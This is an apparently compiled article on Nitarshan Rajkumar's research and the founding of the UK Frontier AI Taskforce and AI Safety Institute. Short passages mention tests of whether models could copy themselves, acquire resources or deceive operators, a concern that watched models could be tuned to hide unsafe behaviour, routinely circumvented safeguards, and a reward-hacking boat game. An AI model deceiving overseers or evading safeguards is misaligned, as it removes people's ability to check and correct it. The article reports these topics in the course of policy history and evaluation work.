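# Nitarshan Rajkumar and the founding of the UK Frontier AI Taskforce and AI Safety Institute

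## Rajkumar's research and British AI policy before the Taskforce, to April 2023

Nitarshan Rajkumar is a machine-learning researcher who paused a Cambridge PhD in 2023 to advise Michelle Donelan, then the UK's technology secretary. He appears in accounts of how the British government began running its own tests on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, whose risks are least understood. The team that runs these tests started in April 2023 as the Foundation Model Taskforce. It became the Frontier AI Taskforce ("the Taskforce" below) that September, the AI Safety Institute ("the institute") in November, and the AI Security Institute in February 2025.

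Ian Hogarth, who chaired the Taskforce, wrote in its progress report (Frontier AI Taskforce, 2023) that Rajkumar was the department's only frontier AI researcher when Hogarth arrived in June 2023. *Nitarshan Rajkumar*, a visiting fellow biography from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, says he "co-founded" the AI Safety Institute. Fellows usually supply such biographies themselves, so Hogarth's account is more independent, though he was praising a colleague.

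### Research at Mila and Cambridge

Rajkumar earned a bachelor's degree in computer science at the University of Waterloo and worked as a software engineer at San Francisco startups. He then did a master's at the University of Montreal and Mila, the AI institute that Yoshua Bengio founded. Ferenc Huszár and David Krueger advised his PhD at Cambridge. He was still completing the doctorate in April 2025, according to SCAI's *Nitarshan Rajkumar* (2025), a contributor page on a Singapore government site.

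On *Nitarshan Rajkumar*, his student page at the Computational and Biological Learning Lab, Rajkumar says his master's work covered testing theories of generalisation, reinforcement learning from little data, and measuring what large language models can do. He also mentions an interest in policy for artificial general intelligence.

Rajkumar was fourth of eight authors on *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues, 2020), which tested 24 "generalisation measures". These are quantities proposed to predict the gap between a neural network's error on its training data and its error on new data. The researchers trained image classifiers thousands of times, varying width, depth, learning rate and the amount of training data. They then checked, over more than 1.6 million pairs of runs, whether each measure identified the run with the larger gap. Earlier work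 had averaged such results across settings, but this paper scored each measure by its worst setting, using its "robust error", the largest expected error in any environment of the family under study. By that standard, no measure did better than chance, and every one failed completely under some change of settings. Most worked for changes in training-set size, but all had problems with changes in width and depth.

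He had a larger part in the second line of research. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error from rewards, usually with far more trials than a person would need. Schwarzer, Rajkumar and colleagues (2021), in *Pretraining Representations for Data-Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, trained a network on recorded Atari play before it received any scores. From the recordings, it learned to predict what follows an action, to work out which action led from one state to another, and to choose actions that reach a given state quickly. It then played 26 games for points, with 100,000 steps per game, or about two hours of play per game for a person. In the best setting, the method approached human-level performance. The recordings contained 3 to 6 million steps per game, while rival methods used 250 million to 4 billion.

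### Testing Codex in 2022

The third line of research is the closest to what the Taskforce would do. An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do or how it behaves, and governments mostly want evaluations of dangerous abilities. Rajkumar, Li and Bahdanau (2022) tested a harmless one in *Evaluating the Text-to-SQL Capabilities of Large Language Models*. They measured how well Codex, an OpenAI model trained on computer code, could turn English questions into SQL, a standard language for querying databases. One of their sample prompts includes the question "What is Kyle's id?" about a small database of high-school pupils.

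They took their questions from the public benchmark Spider, gave Codex no extra training, and varied the prompt. In the results below, execution accuracy is the share of queries that returned the right result. Test-suite accuracy is a stricter check that a query means the same as the reference answer.

| What the prompt contained | Execution accuracy | Test-suite accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 8.3% | 8.2% |
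| Question and an informal outline of the tables | 56.8% | 47.5% |
| Question and formal table definitions | 59.9% | 50.0% |
| The same, plus 1 sample row per table | 64.8% | 53.7% |
| The same, plus 3 sample rows | 67.0% | 55.1% |
| The same, plus 10 sample rows | 63.3% | 52.4% |

The paper's text gives the best test-suite score as 56.5%, but its tables give 55.1%. The top result roughly matched the state of the art in December 2020, though by 2022 a model with task-specific training had reached 79.1% execution accuracy. The largest version of GPT-3, OpenAI's general text model, scored 26.3%.

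Rajkumar then reviewed 100 of the queries that ran but failed the test suite, and judged 31% of them acceptable. Some of these returned a useful extra column, and others handled ties differently from the reference. If that share holds for all such failures, Codex's real accuracy was closer to 66% than 55%. Other queries were plainly wrong or relied on odd shortcuts. For a question about cars by the American Motor Company, Codex filtered on maker number 1 instead of the company's name.

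The team also checked whether Codex had memorised Spider's questions, which are on GitHub. They gave it verbatim fragments of the file containing them, and it failed to reproduce the rest. They did not use Spider's held-out test set, because that would have meant sending the questions to OpenAI, which might then have trained on them. The researchers could use Codex only through OpenAI's interface. Without the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, they could not run it themselves or study it directly, and could only guess at its size.

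According to the paper, Rajkumar ran these experiments, did the error analysis and wrote most of the text. Raymond Li ran a further set with worked examples in the prompt, in which Codex beat a rival model that had been trained on the same few examples. The scores are too old to be a guide to current models, but the finding about prompts remains more relevant. The same model performed terribly or competently depending on the prompt, so a low score can be the result of a poor test.

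### The argument about agentic systems

By early 2023 Rajkumar had also co-written *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik and colleagues, 2023), which argues that researchers should anticipate the harms of AI agents before companies deploy them widely. AI agents are systems that pursue a goal over many steps with limited supervision. Rajkumar is one of the paper's 22 authors and one of 11 credited with major writing. Most of that group is listed in random order, so his position doesn't indicate how much he contributed.

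The authors decline to draw a line between agents and everything else. In their account a system becomes more agentic as it has more of four traits, particularly in combination:

- underspecification: it can reach a goal without instructions on how to do so
- directness of impact: it acts on the world with no human in between
- goal-directedness: it behaves as if its designers built it for a particular measurable objective
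- long-term planning: its decisions depend on one another, or look far ahead

Their example is a literature review. With a search engine, the user types queries, reads papers and compiles notes. A more agentic system would do all of this given only the topic, so the user would not need to choose the relevant papers and would not be able to choose them.

Some of the harms they expect are slow and diffuse. They cite evidence that a single rent-setting algorithm may have pushed up housing costs across the US, though no one decision looked important. Other harms concern power, since people might hand decisions to systems whose plans they cannot follow, or the few companies able to build such systems might gain still more control. Others are hard to foresee. One program, trained to score points in a boat-racing game, left the course and circled forever because circling scored more points. They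 worry that systems used in finance or health care could fail in the same way.

One objection is that talk of machine agency absolves developers of responsibility. Chan and colleagues answer that it need not, just as an employer can be liable for negligent hiring when an employee does harm. That seems right. Another objection is that forecasts of increasingly agentic systems make them look inevitable. Their reply to this is weaker. They say that one can campaign for a ban and still prepare for the campaign to fail, provided one frames the work carefully. They forecast only that scaling up existing methods would produce appreciably more agentic systems, which has happened. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a study of developers who use software agents, still cites the paper, and Rajkumar has since co-written more on the subject.

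Their remedies include limits on computing power, a ban on highly agentic systems in sectors such as energy and the military, and a body that would vet algorithms before release as the US vets drugs. They also criticise Britain by name because it regulated only the applications of AI, sector by sector. The EU's draft law had a similar gap, which left the development of agentic systems "effectively unregulated". The paper has too many authors to tell whether Rajkumar wrote that passage, but he was one of them, and he was about to join the ministry responsible for the policy.

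### British AI policy in early 2023

Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who carried out a review in 2017, told a UK Parliament committee that the review led to the Office for AI and the AI Council, and that both worked on the 2021 national AI strategy. The Office for AI was a joint unit of the business ministry (BEIS) and the digital and culture ministry (DCMS). The AI Council gave ministers independent expert advice.

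By 2022 the government had adopted what it called a "pro-innovation" approach to AI. According to *From Turing to Tomorrow*, a study of UK regulation, ministers told existing regulators to apply a light touch and to govern how AI was used, not the underlying technology. The financial regulator would oversee a bank's chatbot, for example, but no regulator was responsible for examining the model underneath.

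ChatGPT's release in late 2022 put this arrangement in doubt. That December, the AI Council urged ministers to build national capability in large language models, and it returned to the subject in an April 2023 briefing, *The UK foundation models opportunity*. Developers train foundation models on very large unlabelled datasets and can then adapt them to many tasks. These models cost so much to build and run that a few large companies led the field, and the council warned that the longer government waited, the harder the gap would be to close. It was, in effect, asking for state capacity, meaning a government's ability to do something with its own staff, skills and equipment.

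The council listed seven functions for this national capability, starting with rigorous testing of models and ending with national security. The others were responsible research, business growth, public-sector adoption, open research and international collaboration. So testing was on the agenda before Rajkumar took his job at DSIT, but as one item in a programme that was largely about growth and competitiveness. Hall later worried that the government was concentrating too much on the safety of "what they are now calling frontier models" and had lost focus on much of the 2021 strategy.

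In February 2023 the government created the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), with Donelan at its head. That spring it committed £900 million to computing capacity in the Budget and set out its approach to regulation in a white paper. The government abolished DSIT in 2026. Dods Political Intelligence's *Kanishka Narayan* reported that the Institute for Government had warned that this risked losing focus and expertise.

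The AI Council dates the announcement of the Taskforce to March, while Computer Weekly dates it to April, with £100 million of funding. Both may be right, since a footnote in the council's briefing points to the Integrated Review Refresh, a security and foreign policy paper that probably contained a first mention, with the money following in April. According to the Centre for Science and Policy's page *Sam Cannicott*, the Office for AI team under Cannicott handled the white paper and was already working to establish the Taskforce.

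### When Rajkumar joined, and in what role

According to Hogarth's report, Rajkumar joined DSIT in April 2023, after Donelan recruited him. UKTN's *AI Safety Institute co-creator leaves civil service* (August 2024) quotes his farewell post, which describes "two years" in the civil service, though April 2023 to August 2024 is only 16 months.

UKTN reported that he had advised "the tech department and its predecessor" for two years, which would put his start around August 2022. He could have held a post that early, since the Office for AI existed then under BEIS and DCMS. But no known official record shows one, and the reporter may have mentioned a predecessor only because two years reached back before DSIT existed. The Oxford and SCAI biographies mention only one government job, as adviser to the Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology, an office that dates from February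 2023. Matt Clifford, the prime minister's representative for the AI Safety Summit, credited him with progress in state capacity "over the last 18 months", which fits neither account exactly.

April 2023 is the safer date for the DSIT job because Hogarth gave it in an official report five months later. "Two years" could be a rounded figure, or it could include earlier work that has no public record.

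His status also needs explaining, because "adviser" can mean two different jobs in British government. A special adviser is a political appointee chosen by a minister. They may take the party's side, and their job ends when the minister leaves office. A civil service policy adviser must be impartial and normally stays on when the government changes. Some people move from one role to the other. Trendall (2026), in *Ex-Sunak adviser appointed to DSIT civil service role*, reported that Henry de Zoete, once a special adviser to Michael Gove, had taken a civil service post advising on AI and investment.

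Rajkumar was very probably an ordinary civil servant rather than a political special adviser, although Donelan's personal recruitment of him sounds like a political appointment. His Oxford biography gives his title as "Senior Policy Adviser", and Hogarth, in the AI Safety Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024), called him the Secretary of State's "AI Policy Advisor". Rajkumar wrote that he had left "the UK civil service", and Clifford called him a "dedicated civil servant". None of this is conclusive, since special advisers are technically temporary civil servants. The timing of his departure slightly supports the civil service reading. A special adviser's job would have ended when Donelan lost office at the July 2024 election, and Rajkumar announced his departure a month later, though he could have posted the news late. The government's published lists of special advisers could confirm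 his status.

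## Building the Frontier AI Taskforce, April to October 2023

The Taskforce began as a programme to bring AI into the British economy, but within two months ministers had turned it mainly towards safety research. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and Donelan announced its first £100 million on 24 April 2023, the month Rajkumar joined DSIT. According to the UK government's press release, *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, the money would fund infrastructure for foundation models and public-service procurement, with the first pilots due within six months. The release presented safety mostly as a way to win the trust of businesses and the public, although Donelan also called safety the greatest capability Britain could develop. The Taskforce had first been mentioned in the Integrated Review Refresh in March, according to the same release.

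On 24 May Sunak met Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic at Downing Street. According to TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025), he surprised them by turning from economic opportunity to risk and asking why they had signed a declaration that ranked AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety did not publish the statement that best fits this description until 30 May, so either Sunak knew of it early or the magazine's sources misremembered. TIME also reports that each of the three agreed to give the government access to models before release. The UK government's official statement, *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), mentions only a promise to "work closely" with the Taskforce.

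Chloe Smith attended that meeting as Technology Secretary. She was standing in for Donelan and still held the post in mid-June, so Donelan, who had recruited Rajkumar, was away for much of the time the Taskforce was being set up. No published account describes Rajkumar's work under Smith.

In his *PM London Tech Week speech* on 12 June, Sunak (2023) announced the companies' promise of access. He presented the £100 million as safety funding and said no other government was dedicating as much. Seven weeks earlier, his government had earmarked the same sum for infrastructure and procurement.

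Six days later the government named Ian Hogarth as chair. Hogarth had founded the concert-listings company Songkick and the investment fund Plural, and had co-written the *State of AI* report, an annual survey of the field, since 2018. His work as an AI investor created conflicts of interest. According to the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, he agreed to sell personal holdings in companies that built foundation models or tools for making them safe. His main job before the autumn summit would be safety research. The team became the Frontier AI Taskforce on 7 September, when he published its first progress report.

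### A start-up with a permanent secretary

Hogarth called the Taskforce "a start-up inside government", but in law it was part of DSIT. The Taskforce stated in that report that the department's permanent secretary, its most senior civil servant, was formally responsible for the Taskforce's spending. DSIT ministers answered to Parliament for it, and the usual Treasury controls and rules on appointments applied.

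Hogarth reported jointly to the prime minister and the Technology Secretary, an unusual arrangement that ministers had modelled on the COVID-19 Vaccine Taskforce. The connection to Downing Street probably helped with staffing, as Ollie Ilott, who became the Taskforce's director, came from Sunak's private office. But it gave the Taskforce no legal power over AI companies, which mattered a good deal once the Taskforce started making requests of them.

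### What Hogarth wrote about Rajkumar

In this report, Hogarth described Rajkumar as the only frontier AI researcher at DSIT, which then employed roughly 1,500 civil servants. He also wrote that Rajkumar had "materially influenced" many of Britain's efforts to invest in frontier AI safety.

Hogarth did not name any of those efforts. Elsewhere in the report he described an advisory board, new hires, outside partnerships and computing infrastructure, but he did not connect any of them to Rajkumar. The initial £100 million is unlikely to be one of the efforts he meant, because Rajkumar had been at DSIT for less than a month when ministers announced it, assuming the April start date is right. The efforts could include the promise of access, the summit and the supercomputers, but that is a guess from the dates, and Hogarth may have meant advice that never became public.

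Hogarth was recruiting when he wrote this passage. He appealed several times in a short document for researchers to apply, and "We need more Nitarshans!" was part of the pitch. The praise can still be sincere, but recruiting gave him a reason to choose a vivid example of what one technical person could do in government.

Rajkumar was one of several people working on the Taskforce. Sam Cannicott's team at the Office for AI was already setting it up, and Matt Clifford was advising ministers on it from April.

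Two people named in the report had earlier connections to Rajkumar. Yoshua Bengio, who founded Mila, joined the advisory board, and David Krueger, one of Rajkumar's PhD advisers, helped to scope the research programme. Rajkumar may have made the introductions. But Bengio is among the best-known AI researchers in the world, and Hogarth had been writing about the field for five years, so the Taskforce could have recruited both men without Rajkumar's help.

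### From 3 years of experience to 50

Hogarth measured the Taskforce's progress in years of frontier AI experience. In June the department had 3 years, all Rajkumar's. By September, 11 weeks later, its researchers had more than 50 years between them. Hogarth wrote that if this was the metric for state capacity, it had grown by an order of magnitude.

Adding up the staff's years of experience was sensible, because it measured expertise that governments find hard to get. Companies were bidding heavily for the same people, and an official who has trained and tested models is much better placed to judge a company's claims about its own. The new staff had worked at DeepMind, Microsoft and research groups such as Redwood Research, and Yarin Gal, an Oxford professor, was to be research director.

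However, the total has serious problems as a measure of what the state could do. The starting point was so low that a second person with Rajkumar's experience would have doubled it. The total also does not show the size of the team, because 50 years could mean 5 people with 10 years each or 25 people with 2 years each. A part-time professor may count for as much as several full-time engineers, and Gal kept his Oxford post. Hogarth also did not define which work counted as "frontier". Rajkumar's 3 years must have been mostly postgraduate research, since he had been at DSIT for only about two months.

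More importantly, years of experience are an input. Even excellent researchers cannot evaluate models they have no access to, and without good tests they will not learn much from access. Hogarth planned to expand the team by another order of magnitude, which would have brought the total to over 500 years of experience, but that figure would not have shown whether the Taskforce could find a dangerous ability in a new model.

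The Taskforce got some of the expertise it lacked from outside organisations. It signed up ARC Evals, a non-profit that had tested whether OpenAI's and Anthropic's models could copy themselves and acquire resources without human help. It also brought in the security firm Trail of Bits, where Heidy Khlaaf would lead the work on cyber risks. Khlaaf had led OpenAI's safety evaluation of Codex, the model that Rajkumar tested on database queries.

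### Negotiating access to the models

The companies had promised "early or priority access to models for research and safety purposes". A week after the speech, TNW's *UK’s ‘early access’ to OpenAI and DeepMind models is a double-edged sword* (2023) noted that it was unclear what they had actually agreed to share. Officials did not know either. As TIME later reported, the government had negotiated the wording with the companies but not the technical details, and a small team in Downing Street was left to work out what the promise meant. There were at least three possibilities:

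- The companies could hand over the model weights, so that government researchers could examine a model's internal workings as well as its answers.
- They could move the models onto secure government hardware, where officials could ask about classified subjects such as nuclear secrets.
- They could provide a link to a model on their own computers. Officials could then put questions to it, but the company might be able to watch.

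The government asked for the weights, but the companies refused. The weights were their most valuable intellectual property, and they had spent millions of dollars protecting them from theft. They also worried that giving the weights to Britain would make it harder to refuse other governments, including undemocratic ones.

Officials then dropped the request. They had concluded that they could run the tests they wanted through a chat interface, and admitted privately that asking had been a mistake. They also thought it more important to keep the companies' goodwill, since the Taskforce depended on it for any access.

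TIME's account suggests this happened fairly quickly, but reports from the time show that talks continued into the autumn. On 29 September, Bloomberg Law's *UK Seeks Greater Access to AI Companies’ Technology* (2023) summarised a Financial Times report that officials were still negotiating to examine the models' internal operations. An Anthropic spokesperson said sharing weights would have "significant security implications", according to Information Age's *UK government calls for AI infrastructure access ahead of global summit*. Anthropic was instead looking at access through an API, which lets outside software send questions to a model on the company's servers.

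These reports are in tension with Hogarth's progress report, published three weeks earlier. Hogarth had written, citing Sunak's announcement, that the companies "have already committed to giving us deep model access". But Sunak had said "early or priority", which describes when the government would get a model, not how much of it researchers could examine. The depth of access was still in dispute.

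The government and the companies eventually compromised on testing the models on the companies' servers. Some researchers feared that a company able to watch the tests could adjust its model to hide unsafe behaviour and pass, so the companies agreed not to log the government's tests or make individual testers identify themselves. The testers agreed to keep classified information out of the models.

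That last condition meant testers needed substitutes for the most sensitive questions. Geoffrey Irving, who became the institute's chief scientist, told TIME that testers could ask about a harmless virus instead of a dangerous one. A model able to give detailed experimental advice on the first could do the same for the second. This is a reasonable way to measure what a model can do, but it is less useful for checking safeguards, because a model might help with the harmless virus and refuse to discuss the dangerous one.

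Asking for the weights was probably a mistake as a negotiating move, since the request strained relations and got nothing. But the officials had a reasonable technical case. Irving said in 2025 that, at the existing level of access, some of the experiments needed for more confidence could only happen inside the companies. He also said that the institute would ask again, "more intensely", if it needed to. But at that stage it lacked the staff and equipment to make good use of the weights.

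The deal gave Britain pre-deployment access, meaning permission to test models before their public release. TIME describes the UK as the first country to reach such an agreement with the leading companies. The agreement was voluntary, so a company could stop cooperating. In September 2026, TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* relayed a Financial Times report that Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1 without first giving it to the institute. This was reportedly the first time this had happened with a major model.

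No published account of these talks found so far mentions Rajkumar. He could have been useful in them, since he had tested Codex through OpenAI's interface and knew from experience what one can and cannot learn that way. But according to TIME, the team that worked on the details was in Downing Street, and Rajkumar worked for DSIT. He may have advised that team or had nothing to do with it.

### The AI Research Resource

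The evidence for Rajkumar's part in the government's supercomputers is a little better, though it seems to come from him. The AI Research Resource is the UK programme of publicly funded supercomputers for AI research. In the farewell post quoted by UKTN, Rajkumar listed it among the things he had spent his time creating. His Oxford biography says he "co-created" the country's supercomputing programme. Clifford and Hogarth do not mention computing in their tributes, and no known official document describes what he did on the programme.

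According to UKRI's *£300 million to launch first phase of new AI Research Resource*, the AI Research Resource followed a recommendation of the Future of Compute Review, and the government gave it £100 million in the March 2023 Budget. If Rajkumar joined DSIT in April, he cannot have originated the programme as an adviser there. If his "two years" in the civil service included earlier work, he might have been involved from the start. Either way, he was in government during the programme's design and expansion, and the Taskforce had a formal role in directing its funding.

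On 1 November 2023 Donelan tripled the budget to £300 million. The UK government's *Technology Secretary announces investment boost* describes two machines. Isambard-AI, at the University of Bristol, would cost £225 million and have 5,000 Nvidia chips, making it ten times as fast as any computer then in Britain. Dawn, at Cambridge, was smaller, with over 1,000 Intel chips. The Taskforce would have priority access to both, which would help it study models whose weights were available but would not give it access to the weights that the companies had withheld.

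A later government contract notice, BidStats' *Monitoring and Evaluation of the AI Research Resource*, puts the programme at £250 million rather than £300 million, and no published explanation accounts for the difference.

The government promised another £500 million in the 2023 Autumn Statement, as Computer Weekly reported. In August 2024 the new Labour government shelved it, together with £800 million for a much larger supercomputer at Edinburgh. According to BBC News' *Government shelves £1.3bn UK tech and AI plans*, DSIT said its previous ministers had promised the money without budgeting for it. The Conservatives replied that officials had expected the department to underspend that year. Both statements could be true, since an expected underspend in one year does not pay for a project lasting several. Edinburgh had already spent £31 million on a building for its machine. The government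 kept the £300 million it had already committed, as The Independent's *Government cuts £1.3bn of UK tech and AI funding* reported. Rajkumar announced his departure the same month, but nothing links it to the cuts.

Labour soon changed course. The OECD's *AI Research Resource (AIRR)* (2026) records a £1 billion commitment, under a plan published in January 2025, to expand the programme's capacity at least 20-fold by 2030. Edinburgh is also to get a new supercomputer after all.

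The government said in 2023 that the machines would be running from summer 2024. Isambard-AI started full service in summer 2025, according to the University of Bristol's *One year on, UK's most powerful AI supercomputer is driving breakthroughs*. Even so, the consultancy London Economics called the speed of the set-up "remarkable" by the standards of government infrastructure, in an official evaluation described by Salmon (2026) in *The AI Research Resource and the UK’s compute needs*. The evaluation counted 414 projects from 43 universities, and around two-fifths of users said that access had led to new innovations, products or services. That figure is self-reported and excludes people who failed to get access.

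Supply is already tight. London Economics found that capacity met demand during the period it studied, but saw signs of strain as the government allocated more time to start-ups. The University of Bristol says that every call for access to Isambard-AI has drawn more applications than it could accept. In the year to November 2026, Isambard-AI fell from 11th to 15th in the world supercomputer rankings, and Dawn fell from 92nd to 117th.

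The planned 20-fold expansion may not keep up with demand. In another report that Salmon describes, the consultancy Technopolis estimates that British demand for AI computing will grow around 30-fold by 2031, from 33–40 billion hours a year on a standard Nvidia chip to 1.1 trillion. National programmes meet about 15% of current demand. If both the forecast and the expansion plan hold, the Resource will probably meet a smaller share of demand in 2031 than it does now.

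## The Bletchley summit and the AI Safety Institute, from November 2023

By autumn 2023 the Taskforce had researchers but only a loose promise of access to the companies' models. The AI Safety Summit, which Britain hosted at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November, extended that promise to more companies and governments but did not make it much more precise. On the second day Sunak announced that the Taskforce would become a permanent body, the AI Safety Institute.

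### What the summit produced

On the first day of the summit, the government announced the Bletchley Declaration, which 28 countries and the European Union had signed. Perrigo (2023), in *U.K.’s AI Safety Summit Ends With Limited, but Meaningful, Progress*, reported that the signatories included the US, China and India. They agreed that AI posed short-term and longer-term risks, that developers were responsible for making powerful systems safe, and that governments should work together to identify and reduce the risks. Getting the US and China to sign the same statement was an achievement, but the delegates did not try to agree on enforceable limits.

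On the second day Sunak said that AI companies had agreed to give governments early access to their models for safety tests. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had already promised Britain much the same in June. Perrigo noted that Sunak did not explain how the new agreement differed, or whether governments would get the model weights. The main difference was probably that more countries and companies took part. Hogarth wrote in the AI Safety Institute's May 2024 progress report that 11 countries and the leading companies, now including Meta, had agreed to collaborate on evaluations.

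Donelan asked the companies to publish their safety policies, and they did. In December she told MPs that nobody had seen all the leading companies' policies before, according to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023). Anyone could now compare them with each other and with the government's guidance on good practice.

The summit also led to an international scientific report on advanced AI. Britain commissioned Yoshua Bengio to chair the writing group, and a panel of representatives from the countries at the summit advised it. The group would summarise existing research and make no policy recommendations. An interim version appeared in May 2024 with contributions from 30 countries, the EU and the UN. Hogarth said the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change had inspired the report. The institute provided the secretariat and Bengio also sat on the institute's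 advisory board, so the review was only partly independent, although officials have called it independent.

Some attendees were unhappy with the summit. Vidushi Marda, of the non-profit REAL ML, asked why most of the civil society delegates came from the US and Britain, and said that the important decisions were opaque even to people in the room. Amba Kak, who directs the AI Now Institute, complained of "complete industry capture", though she welcomed a late widening of the agenda to nearer-term harms. Connor Leahy, a critic of the large developers who runs the AI safety company Conjecture, was more positive. He told Perrigo that such meetings laid the groundwork for policy, even though policy was not made there.

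The US also competed for attention. Two days before the summit, President Biden signed an order requiring companies to notify the government when they trained potentially dangerous models and to share safety test results before release. During the summit, Vice President Kamala Harris announced an American AI Safety Institute. Donelan later told MPs that neither announcement was a coincidence and that the two governments were working in lockstep. Even so, the British government was only asking companies for information that the American government required them to provide.

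### The founding paper

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology set out the government's plan in *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), which Donelan presented to Parliament. The institute's mission was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid or unexpected advances in AI. It would evaluate advanced systems, carry out basic safety research, and pass information between governments, companies, researchers and the public.

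The paper gives several reasons for the state to do this work. Companies tested their own models without a common standard, and outsiders could not verify the results. Some tests also needed secret knowledge that only governments had, for example about weapons. Finally, ministers could not write good rules for a technology they did not understand.

The first evaluations would cover four areas:

- **Dual-use capabilities:** whether a model could help someone carry out a cyberattack, acquire weapons or run a disinformation campaign
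- **Societal impacts:** bias, manipulation, loss of privacy and damage to democracy, which the institute would study partly after release, using data on how people used the systems
- **System safety and security:** how well safeguards held up when testers attacked them, by hand or automatically
- **Loss of control:** whether a model could deceive its operators, copy itself or adapt when people tried to intervene

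Officials openly acknowledged that such evaluations might miss the full extent of a model's abilities and could not guarantee that its safeguards worked. One proposed research topic was the "evaluation-capability gap", where testers underestimate what a system can do. Rajkumar had seen an example in his own tests of Codex. He may have raised the problem with the paper's drafters, but it was familiar to most people who tested language models.

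The institute was "not a regulator" and would not decide government regulation, declare any system safe or have a say over releases. Its access to models was also uncertain, because the companies had promised access to the Taskforce, and the government could only say it would seek the same for the institute. In its launch announcement, *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, the government promised that developers would not be "marking their own homework" on safety, but they could still withhold a model from the institute.

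The new body also had a narrower remit than the Taskforce. It took over the safety research and evaluations, while other parts of DSIT kept the work on public-sector uses of AI and on Britain's AI industry. This completed the move away from the economic programme ministers had announced in April.

### Why the institute had no legal powers

Donelan defended this design before the committee on 13 December. She said that a law took about a year to pass, while the next generation of models would arrive within six months. She also said that the government did not yet understand the risks well enough to legislate, and that a rushed law might stifle innovation. She accepted that every country would have to legislate eventually. For comparison, she cited the EU's AI Office, which would regulate as well as evaluate, but she had heard in Brussels that it would take two to three years to become fully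 functional.

Greg Clark, the committee's Conservative chair, was not satisfied. The government had said in its white paper that it expected to require existing regulators to take account of its AI principles, and Clark asked what harm a one-clause bill to do this would cause. Donelan replied that it would be peculiar to legislate on only that aspect of AI.

Her point about speed is a good reason to start the institute without waiting for a law, but a much weaker reason not to prepare one in the meantime. The government could have run voluntary tests while drafting a bill to make them compulsory, and what it learned from the tests would have improved the bill.

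### Who created the institute

The evidence is clearest for the two politicians, Sunak and Donelan. According to TIME, Sunak invited the heads of the AI companies to the summit when he met them in May. He also announced the testing agreement and the institute. Hogarth credited him with organising the summit, and Donelan with the partnerships with the American and Canadian institutes. Hogarth reported to both, so he had reason to be generous, but these were public acts and nobody disputes them.

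Donelan wrote the foreword to the institute's founding paper. She told the committee that the institute was "a part of the Department", so she was the minister answerable to Parliament for its work. When an MP asked about its management, she said that Hogarth led it and that Bengio and Anne Keast-Butler, the head of the intelligence agency GCHQ, sat on its advisory panel.

Hogarth chaired the Taskforce and then the institute, without pay, and did much of the public recruiting. Ollie Ilott directed both organisations. His position suggests that he ran them day to day, but the published accounts include little about what he did. They also include little about Matt Clifford's work. Clifford had advised on the Taskforce since April and, as the prime minister's representative for the summit, presumably led much of the preparation, but neither the launch announcement nor Hogarth's May 2024 report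 mentions him.

Two other people have received credit more recently. UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* reported in August 2026 that Henry de Zoete, who had advised Sunak, "played a key role in the initial establishment" of the institute. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) credits Leung, the institute's chief technology officer, with "a leading role in establishing" it. Leung joined in October 2023, weeks before the launch, so the credit must mostly be for building the technical team afterwards. Both tributes were made in announcing new appointments, and people tend to be generous about past work on such occasions.

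The strongest descriptions of Rajkumar's role come from sources close to him. "Co-founded" appears in his Oxford profile, and "co-creator" appears in the headline of UKTN's 2024 report on his departure, which quoted his farewell post. The founding paper does not name him, and Hogarth's May 2024 report mentions him only as the one AI researcher in the department when Hogarth arrived.

None of this makes "co-founded" false. A government body doesn't have founders in the way a company does, and Rajkumar was advising the responsible minister throughout the months in which officials designed the institute. He very likely contributed, but no known document shows which decisions were his. DSIT had around 120 people in dedicated AI teams by December 2023, according to its permanent secretary, Sarah Munby, and at least half a dozen people could claim to be co-founders.

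### The first results

The institute grew quickly, and in May 2024 Hogarth reported that it had more than 30 technical researchers. It had also released Inspect, its software for running evaluations, free for anyone to use. Other governments and some leading developers soon adopted Inspect.

Ilott and Leung write in *Our First Year* that the institute had evaluated 16 models by November 2024. They describe three kinds of test. In automated benchmarks, a model answers hundreds of questions, which gives a quick measure of its abilities. In red-teaming, specialists in a particular threat probe the model through detailed scenarios. In uplift studies, which resemble medical trials, the institute gives novices or students an AI model and measures whether it makes them better at a potentially harmful task.

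TIME repeated the figure of 16 in January 2025 and added that at least three of the models, Google's Gemini Ultra, OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, were tested before their public launch. A warning is most useful at that stage, while the company can still delay or change the model. The figure of 16 includes models that were already public, so it is a poor measure of how well the agreement on early access was working.

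The public results were mixed. In April 2024 the institute tested several models already on the market and found that even basic "jailbreaks", prompts that get round a model's safeguards, worked on them. This confirmed the founding paper's statement that current safeguards could not stop determined people. A joint test with the American institute found that a version of Claude was better than any other model the two institutes had tested at software engineering tasks that might speed up AI research, but that its safeguards could also be "routinely circumvented".

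Two of TIME's sources said the Gemini Ultra test found no significant new risks. Irving, the chief scientist, told the magazine that the science was not strong enough to rule out all risks, so such a result could mean either that the model was safe in the areas tested or that the tests missed something.

The Taskforce received an initial investment of £100 million, which was not an annual budget. TIME gives the same figure for the institute's public funding and puts it at about ten times the budget of its American counterpart. The government promised to continue the Taskforce's 2024–25 funding annually until the end of the decade, provided that the institute could show it still needed the money. The founding paper did not put a figure on that annual amount.

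### Criticisms and replies

Critics have focused most on the institute's dependence on the companies it tests. TIME wrote that it could be seen as a "taxpayer-funded helper" to companies worth billions, which could release dangerous models whatever the tests found. Irving conceded part of this, saying that the institute wanted to keep good relations with the companies and that this was hard to avoid "in a purely voluntary regime". Anthropic's reported release of Mythos 5.1 in September 2026 without a prior British test shows that this dependence was a real risk.

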